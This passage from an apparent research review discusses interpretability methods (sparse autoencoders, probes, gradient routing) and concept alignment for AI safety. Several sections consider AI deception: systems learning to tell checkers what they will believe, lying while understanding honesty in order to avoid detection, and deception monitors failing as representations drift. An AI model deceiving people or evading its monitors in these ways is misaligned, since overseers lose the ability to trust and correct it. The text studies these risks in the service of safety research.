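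They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. Wider or sparser autoencoders had more of it, and none matched a linear probe at identifying first letters. Their measure counted only clear cases, so it probably underestimates the problem. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for sparse autoencoders, also counts cases in which a feature is only partly absorbed or several latents absorb it.

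An autoencoder with a latent for "hand holding a cup" could similarly have a "hand" latent that stays off whenever a hand holds a cup. A researcher who looked at the pictures that most activated the "hand" latent would see only hands and wouldn't notice that hands holding cups were missing.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Autoencoders can also find features that look meaningful in networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared trained language models with copies that had randomised weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for these judgements were similar for trained and random networks. When the researchers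 gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance.

One explanation Heap and colleagues consider is that text already consists of sparse, meaningful parts, and a random network preserves much of that structure. A latent that responds to the word "hand" is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing about hands.

But the latents differed in ways the scores didn't measure. In random networks, most latents responded to only one or a few words. Latents became more abstract in later layers of trained networks, but not of random ones. Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies that also found clear differences between trained and random networks, for one-layer language models and for networks that play chess. These results suggest that the descriptions are a weak test, not that autoencoders find nothing the network learned.

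Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In one version, they kept each latent's direction close to its random starting point. The table gives their main comparison.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe using the best latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
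| Success at changing one fact and not others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

"Near random" directions could still learn a considerable amount, because they only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting directions, so up to 36 per cent of a direction's squared length could be new. With completely fixed random directions, the explained variance fell to 0.58, and the score for changing facts fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The results still show that high scores on these tests are weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the network's own features. Korznikov and colleagues present them as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of autoencoders.

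The features a sparse autoencoder finds also depend on its random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in these starting weights. In one case with about 131,000 latents, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. They conclude that an autoencoder divides up the activations in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses.

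Treating the features that sparse autoencoders find as hypotheses to test is a reasonable defence of the method. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) takes this approach with image networks. If a latent seems to represent hands, a researcher can change it and see what happens. But a researcher can't test a latent the autoencoder never formed, so the absence of a "hand" latent is little evidence that the network has no concept of a hand.

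### Looking for a named concept

A researcher who has a concept in mind can search for it directly. A probe trained on labelled hands would find the weak hand feature in the example above despite the much stronger movement feature, because the hand feature only has to be strong relative to the noise along its own direction. This probably explains part of the advantage of linear probes over autoencoders in Chanin and colleagues' tests, since the labels specified which distinction mattered.

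Decoys remain a problem even with labels, but holding the conspicuous feature fixed helps here too. If the researcher compares only pictures in which nothing moves, movement adds no variance, and even principal component analysis would find the hand feature.

Interventions can confirm that a network uses a feature, but researchers have to find the feature first. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change by using the same tools that favour strong features. A strong intervention on one feature may also overwhelm the effects of others, making that feature look like the only cause of the behaviour. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as completely as possible, so researchers can tell when the features they have found don't account for all of it.

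For example, a researcher could replace a network's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and test each ability separately. If the network still recognised cups but could no longer follow gaze, the reconstruction must be missing something that gaze following needs. This loss might not show in an average score, especially if few of the test pictures depended on gaze.

### Giving the concept a known place

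Instead of searching for a concept after training, engineers can choose in advance where the network will learn it. The method that led the originator of the inaccessibility argument to take direct genetic access more seriously is gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. It leaves the network's calculations unchanged but controls which parts of the network learn from each example. If *g* is the gradient that would normally pass back through a unit, the method replaces it with

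*g*′ = *mg*,

where *m* is a mask chosen for that example and unit. A mask of 1 lets the unit learn as usual, and a mask of 0 blocks the learning signal through it. For a picture of a hand, an engineer could set the mask to 1 for ten chosen units and 0 for the rest of the layer.

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on an autoencoder that compressed images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They sent the learning signals for digits 0 to 4 through half of these numbers and those for 5 to 9 through the other half, and penalized large values. They then trained a separate network on each half to rebuild the images. The network using the half meant for 5 to 9 produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half contained little information about those digits.

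Cloud and colleagues routed a language model's learning about the word "California" to a single dimension. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words. Their explanation is that once the chosen part has learned something useful for related examples, it reduces the error on them, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing. They call this absorption too, but here it helps, because labelling some examples can put a broader concept in the chosen place.

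The separation isn't always clean. In a larger language model, the researchers routed 20 virology-related words to one region and then deleted that region. The model's error initially rose by 1.94 on ordinary text and 1.69 on virology text, so the region must have held much else that the model needed. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two virology examples, the remaining increases were 0.03 on ordinary text and 0.18 on virology text. This is good evidence that virology was partly localised in the region, but not that the region held only virology. The results also depend on choices such as which words to route and how large a region to use.

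A later method, introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), blocks changes to chosen weights instead of blocking the signals passing through units. Blocking those signals also alters what earlier layers learn and lets some of the routed information into weights outside the chosen region. On ordinary examples, the method sets the chosen weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.

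*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies a similar idea to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each input to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The method trains chosen experts on the knowledge to be moved and keeps general data away from those experts. It is designed to move knowledge that other experts already contain, so engineers don't need to plan for it before the original training.

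### Does a built-in bias make checking easier?

A built-in bias toward a concept can make that concept easier to check, because the designer knows what to look for. In the hand model, mover events could supply examples for a probe as well as for training. A researcher could also use the cue to predict likely mistakes, such as detecting anything that moves objects, and test the model on claws and resting hands. In Byrnes's account, each predictor's output line has a fixed place, so a researcher would know where to measure its response even without knowing where the cortex represents the corresponding concept.

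The bias might also make the concept more conspicuous inside the network. Lampinen and colleagues found that training a hard feature first, or showing it more often, tended to strengthen its representation. A cue that led a network to learn hands early, from many examples, might strengthen its representation of hands in the same way. This is a plausible extension of their results, but their networks learned from ordinary labels rather than a built-in cue.

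Gradient routing could combine these advantages by using mover events to decide which examples train a chosen set of units. Hands don't cause every mover event, so those units would also receive examples of other things. The units would have to learn resting hands through the same kind of spread that occurred from "California" to "Oregon". A researcher could test those units and also train a probe on the rest of the layer to see whether the network had learned hands there too.

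Knowing the intended concept makes it easier to find a weak representation of it, but it doesn't help with concepts the designer never considered. A network built to learn hands might also rely on the sound of a cupboard door to predict where a hand will go next. A probe for hands would not reveal this, and an autoencoder might miss it too if the network represented the sound only weakly.

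## Would matching concepts make AI systems safer?

Suppose factory staff instruct a robot to keep a press open whenever there is a hand inside. If the robot's concept of a hand is "thing that is moving an object", it will hold the press open while a worker adjusts a part, but close it on a worker whose hand is resting there. A stronger motive to obey wouldn't help, because the robot is already obeying the instruction as its own concepts define it. People state instructions and values in human concepts, so a system with different concepts can follow them and still do harm.

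### Concepts before values

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general argument. Most discussion of AI alignment is about value alignment, or getting AI systems to share human values. The paper argues that concept alignment, or getting AI systems to understand the world through the same concepts as people, has to come first.

Rane and colleagues give the example of a young child who watches an adult pour the same amount of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one, and still believes the tall glass holds more. The child and the adult could both want equal shares but disagree about whether the shares are equal, and teaching the child to care more about fairness wouldn't resolve that disagreement. A more serious example is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian. They attribute the death to the car's lack of a concept of crossing the street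 away from a crosswalk.

Sharing a language doesn't guarantee shared concepts. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined a linguist who sees a speaker of an unknown language point at a rabbit and say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", "stage in a rabbit's life" or "undetached rabbit part", and everything the linguist observes would fit all three. Similarly, a chatbot could use "hand" correctly in every conversation so far without having the human concept of a hand.

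Current training methods don't remove this doubt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank examples of a system's behaviour, and training makes highly ranked behaviour more likely. Rane and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly how this feedback affects the system's concepts. If the people ranking the factory robot's behaviour saw only examples with moving hands, they would find nothing wrong with it.

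Rane and colleagues propose studying how much understanding people share, using that level as the minimum for AI systems, and designing the systems to clear up differences through interaction. They don't ask for a perfect match. One person may picture a red apple and another a green one, but the two can still talk about apples and correct any misunderstanding as they go.

The examples show that a mismatch can make a good instruction fail, but not that concepts always have to come before values. Two physicists with different concepts of motion can still agree not to falsify their data. For some concepts, values may come first, since deciding what counts as "harm" is partly deciding what matters. A mismatch is dangerous only if the system meets a case where the concepts differ and acting on the wrong one does serious damage. Image classifiers, for example, work well on most ordinary photographs,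 even though a tiny change to a picture can make one mistake a gorilla for a school bus.

Researchers could test the argument by giving instructions to systems with known mismatches, in situations where the system's concepts differ from human ones. If those systems acted as safely as well-matched ones, perhaps because they asked for help when unsure, concept alignment would look less like a precondition.

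### Learning honesty as people do

Researchers in a small programme hope to use what they learn about human learning to give AI systems good values as well as familiar concepts. *Human inductive biases*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, gives their reasoning: people learn trust, honesty and corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), so if researchers understood how, they might get future AI systems to learn them too. Their long-term aim is a theory of learning that covers both people and machines. The entry estimates that the programme has the equivalent of four full-time workers. The work it lists includes training on human similarity judgments, perceptual initialisation, and research on human judgment and decision-making.

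The programme matters for safety because a system trained to be honest could learn a different rule instead. If people reward a system for answers they believe are honest, the rewards fit "tell the truth" and "say what the checker will believe" almost equally well. Children get similarly ambiguous lessons, because parents can punish only the lies they discover. If many children still come to think that lying is wrong even when nobody finds out, something may make that lesson easier for them to learn than "don't get caught", and engineers might be able to copy it.

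So far, the successes are in vision, and making a network group pictures as people do is very different from making it honest. It is also unclear how much of people's honesty comes from a bias in learning and how much from living among others who can catch and punish them. An AI system much more powerful than the people around it might not face that pressure. There would be much less reason to hope the programme would make AI systems safer if networks with human-like biases learned human-like concepts but were no more honest than other networks when lying benefited them and nobody could check.

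### Copying compassion without spite

Byrnes has a more specific proposal for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with the broad abilities of a human mind. *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: Two paths forward* describes two ways to make an AGI safe if it learns as the brain does. Developers could decide what goals it should have and try to give it exactly those. Or they could work out which innate drives lead people to sometimes behave altruistically, build those drives into the system, and let its goals develop from them. Byrnes recommends working on both, though he is somewhat more optimistic that the second is feasible, since people are an existing example of it.

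The drives need changing, because the same social instincts also produce cruelty. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* lists spite among their products, along with compassion, friendship, love and a sense of justice. Byrnes has suggested that envy and compassion both rely on the same brief simulation of other people's feelings. He would leave out schadenfreude, rage and the lust for power.

In the simplified formula for his circuit, *v* = *afp*, the spite comes from *f* being negative for enemies. An edit might set *f* to zero for them. This would remove the spite without changing compassion for friends, but the system would then be indifferent to its enemies' pain. Making *f* positive for everyone would avoid that indifference.

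Real drives may be harder to separate. Byrnes thinks that developers could adjust compassion and schadenfreude separately, but he expects side effects and calls the situation "a bit of a mess". Other good and bad drives may be inseparable. If the sense of fairness grew out of the same reactions as jealousy, for example, a system without jealousy might not care about fairness.

Even a good copy of human drives wouldn't guarantee human behaviour. Developers could predict an AGI's behaviour by looking at people if it were like them in every respect, but it would probably grow up without a human body or community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as a brain. Its developers might also understand only the part of the circuitry that explains most social behaviour. To predict what the AGI would do, they would need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to produce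 moral intuitions, and Byrnes says nobody has written one. Competition could also push developers to replace generous systems with selfish ones.

Small simulated agents could provide an early test of Byrnes's second path. It would look much less promising if removing the agents' spite also removed their concern for fairness, or if agents with compassionate drives became callous once they had far more power than the others.

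### Would capable systems share human concepts anyway?

Efforts to match concepts may be unnecessary if capable systems learn human concepts on their own. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has done much to develop, is that the world favours certain concepts and that a wide range of capable learners will find them.

The reason is that most details of a thing have no effect at a distance. To predict when a kettle in the next room will whistle, it helps to know how much water it holds and how hot the water is, but not where each molecule is. If *X* is the full state of the kettle and *Y* is something far away, a summary *s*(*X*) is good enough when

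*P*(*Y* | *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *s*(*X*)).

Any learner with limited memory has good reason to keep the summary and discard the rest. If most human concepts are summaries like this, capable AI systems should learn them too, and built-in biases would matter mainly for networks that are small or trained on little data.

Some of the best evidence for the hypothesis comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program. Been Kim, one of the inventors of TCAV, says in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that she and her colleagues found some evidence of human chess concepts in it. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it couldn't have copied those concepts from people. But chess has a few exact rules and a clear way to win, so different learners are more likely to agree about chess than about most things.

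Evidence from other models is harder to interpret. A linear transformation was enough to bring a vision model's odd-one-out choices close to the limit set by human disagreement. This suggests that the model already had much of the necessary information but organised it differently. Vision-language models label animate actors almost perfectly, but they learned from text written by people, so their success is weak evidence about whether they could have learned the concept from the world alone.

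Image classifiers that rely on texture or background are evidence against the hypothesis, because they can succeed at their task without the human concept. Defenders can reply that those networks weren't capable enough. The proof that data can't single out one set of hidden factors isn't decisive either, because it covers arbitrary data and the hypothesis is about structure in the real world.

Differences in people's concepts are also evidence against the broadest version of the hypothesis. Rane and colleagues describe how Aristotelian and Newtonian physicists used the word "motion" for such different things that they could hardly have debated it. Kim's example is the Korean concept *jeong*, an attachment stronger than liking and weaker than love, which is never romantic and takes time to grow. She says outsiders would need to learn a lot about Korean culture to understand it. If people from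 different cultures don't all arrive at *jeong*, there is little reason to expect a machine to. The hypothesis could therefore hold for trees and hands but fail for many of the concepts people use to express their values.

The hypothesis predicts that as systems become more capable, they will agree more with people about boundary cases, even if they learn without human text or labels. If agreement levelled off or fell, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis, and the failures could no longer be explained by the systems being too weak.

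### Understanding honesty without valuing it

Even if a system has exactly the human concept of honesty, it may not care about being honest. Suppose it gives each possible answer a score of

*r* + *wh*,

where *r* is how much the answer helps with its other goals, *h* is 1 for an honest answer and 0 for a lie, and *w* is how much it values honesty. If a lie has an *r* of 10 and the honest answer has an *r* of 7, the system will be honest only if *w* is more than 3. A better concept of honesty makes *h* more accurate but doesn't change *w*. If *w* is zero, the system could tell lies from honest answers perfectly and still lie. Its understanding of what people consider honest might even help it avoid detection.

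A system could use a concept to make excellent predictions and still give it no weight in deciding what to do. This gap is wider than the one between having a concept and using it.

Byrnes makes the same distinction about people. The concept of altruism belongs to the part of the brain that learns, while the circuits that make altruistic acts feel rewarding belong to the part that genes specify. He therefore doubts that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough by itself. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees this way, and some of those people were terribly injured. The comparison is imperfect because a wolf presumably lacks the human concept of kindness as well as the drives, whereas a language model that has read millions of stories about kindness may have the concept.

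Having the concept may at least make the value easier to teach. Natural selection couldn't make early animals want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A model trained on human text already has concepts of good and bad conduct, and further training might build on them. Some evidence suggests it does. When researchers trained language models on insecure code, some began to behave badly in unrelated conversations, as if the training had strengthened a general concept of a bad character. If that interpretation is right, human concepts can help good values spread from a few examples to many situations, but they can spread bad values in the same way.

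The gap would matter less if improving a system's concept of honesty reliably made it more honest without any reward for honest behaviour. The comparison would have to include cases where the system gains by lying, because the score above already leads to an honest answer whenever honesty has no disadvantage.

### When concepts change after the check

A match in concepts may not last either. Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to keep learning after its release. He compares its developers to parents whose children move to a distant city and adopt habits that suit them better there. He thinks the early environment still matters, partly because an AGI might soon do something irreversible or rewrite itself in a way that locks in its early goals.

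One kind of drift changes where the network represents a concept. Suppose a safety monitor measures deception along a fixed direction, and further training rotates the network's direction for deception by 60 degrees. A signal of strength 1 will then give a reading of cos 60°, or 0.5. At 90 degrees the reading will be zero, even if the network still represents deception equally well. A gosling's predictor for "mother" could fail in the same way if its visual inputs changed after the critical period.

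The monitor could update itself by treating its classification of a case as certain whenever its confidence is at least 95 per cent. This might let it follow a concept that shifts slowly, but it might also reinforce its mistakes until it responded to something else. New labels from people would be safer, provided people could still judge the cases.

Another kind of drift changes the boundaries of the concept, which isn't always bad. Rane and colleagues note that "planet" comes from the Greek for "wanderer" and "atom" from the Greek for "indivisible", and few people would want physicists to return to those concepts. If a system learns more than people have, it should probably revise some of its concepts too. Freezing them would preserve human mistakes, but letting them change could leave people unsure how the system now interprets their instructions.

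A concept can also become less safe without changing, if the system uses it to judge more plans. Suppose a system's concept of "safe plan" is wrong about 1 in 100 plans, and the errors are independent. If the system considers 10 plans, there is about a 10 per cent chance that it misjudges at least one. If it considers 1,000, this is almost certain. A misjudged plan does harm only if the system chooses it, but a system that searches hard for effective plans may favour the misjudged plans that succeed by doing something unsafe.

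Researchers could look for drift by repeatedly testing the same concept on boundary cases during a long period of further training. Drift would be much less worrying if fixed monitors stayed accurate on unfamiliar data and people and the system still agreed, even about plans the system had found through extensive search.

### Concepts that people lack

Kim thinks that making machines more like people is only half of the task. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, she describes the concepts of machines and people as only partly overlapping. Machines may lack some human values, and they also have concepts that people don't. She expects much of machines' unexpected behaviour to come from these unfamiliar concepts, so she wants people to learn them, both to prepare for such behaviour and to benefit from what machines have discovered.

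She and her colleagues tried this with AlphaZero and chess grandmasters. AlphaZero chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. For each candidate concept, they looked for a direction *v*, using only a few of the network's units, such that

*v* · *z*_chosen > *v* · *z*_rejected

at each step, where the *z*'s are the network's activations for positions on the line of play that the search chose and on the lines it rejected.

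They then discarded the 96 per cent of concepts that they couldn't teach to another AI system. To find concepts that were new to people, they used positions on which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed, although both already played better than any human. They also kept only the concepts that they could reconstruct more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in human games.

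The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of positions, then saw what AlphaZero would have played, and finally chose moves in new positions that used the same concepts. All of them improved, some considerably, though there were some concepts that none of them learned. In one example, AlphaZero gave up its queen, which players value at nine points, for a bishop and a knight worth six together. People normally do this only for an immediate gain such as checkmate, but AlphaZero did it for a long-term advantage in position.

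This is good evidence that people can learn something useful from a machine's concepts, but weaker evidence about safety, because chess has a clear winner and grandmasters are unusually good at working out the idea behind a move. The concepts that passed the filters may also be the easiest to explain. The discarded 96 per cent may have included important concepts that are very hard to teach, though some may not have been real concepts.

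Kim also argues that assuming machines think in human concepts has misled researchers. Her example is saliency maps, which assign each pixel a number that is meant to show its contribution to a network's answer. In 2018, she and her colleagues found that the maps looked virtually the same after they had randomised a trained network's weights. Later work proved that for a large class of such methods, in the worst case,

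sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1,

where the two terms are the rates at which a user correctly detects that a feature matters and correctly detects that it doesn't. Random guessing gives a total of 1, and a perfect method would give 2. But the fault here seems to lie in the methods. A network whose concepts all matched human ones could produce equally misleading maps, and Kim's own remedy, which is to vary a feature and measure what happens to the output, doesn't require anyone to learn a new concept.

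A control group could study AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions to show how much the concepts themselves helped the grandmasters. If the control group improved just as much, the grandmasters may have learned to imitate AlphaZero's style in general. A more important test for safety would compare how well people who have and haven't learned a machine's concepts can predict its surprising behaviour. If learning the concepts doesn't improve those predictions, teaching them might still produce better chess players, but it would do little to prepare people for the machine's mistakes.
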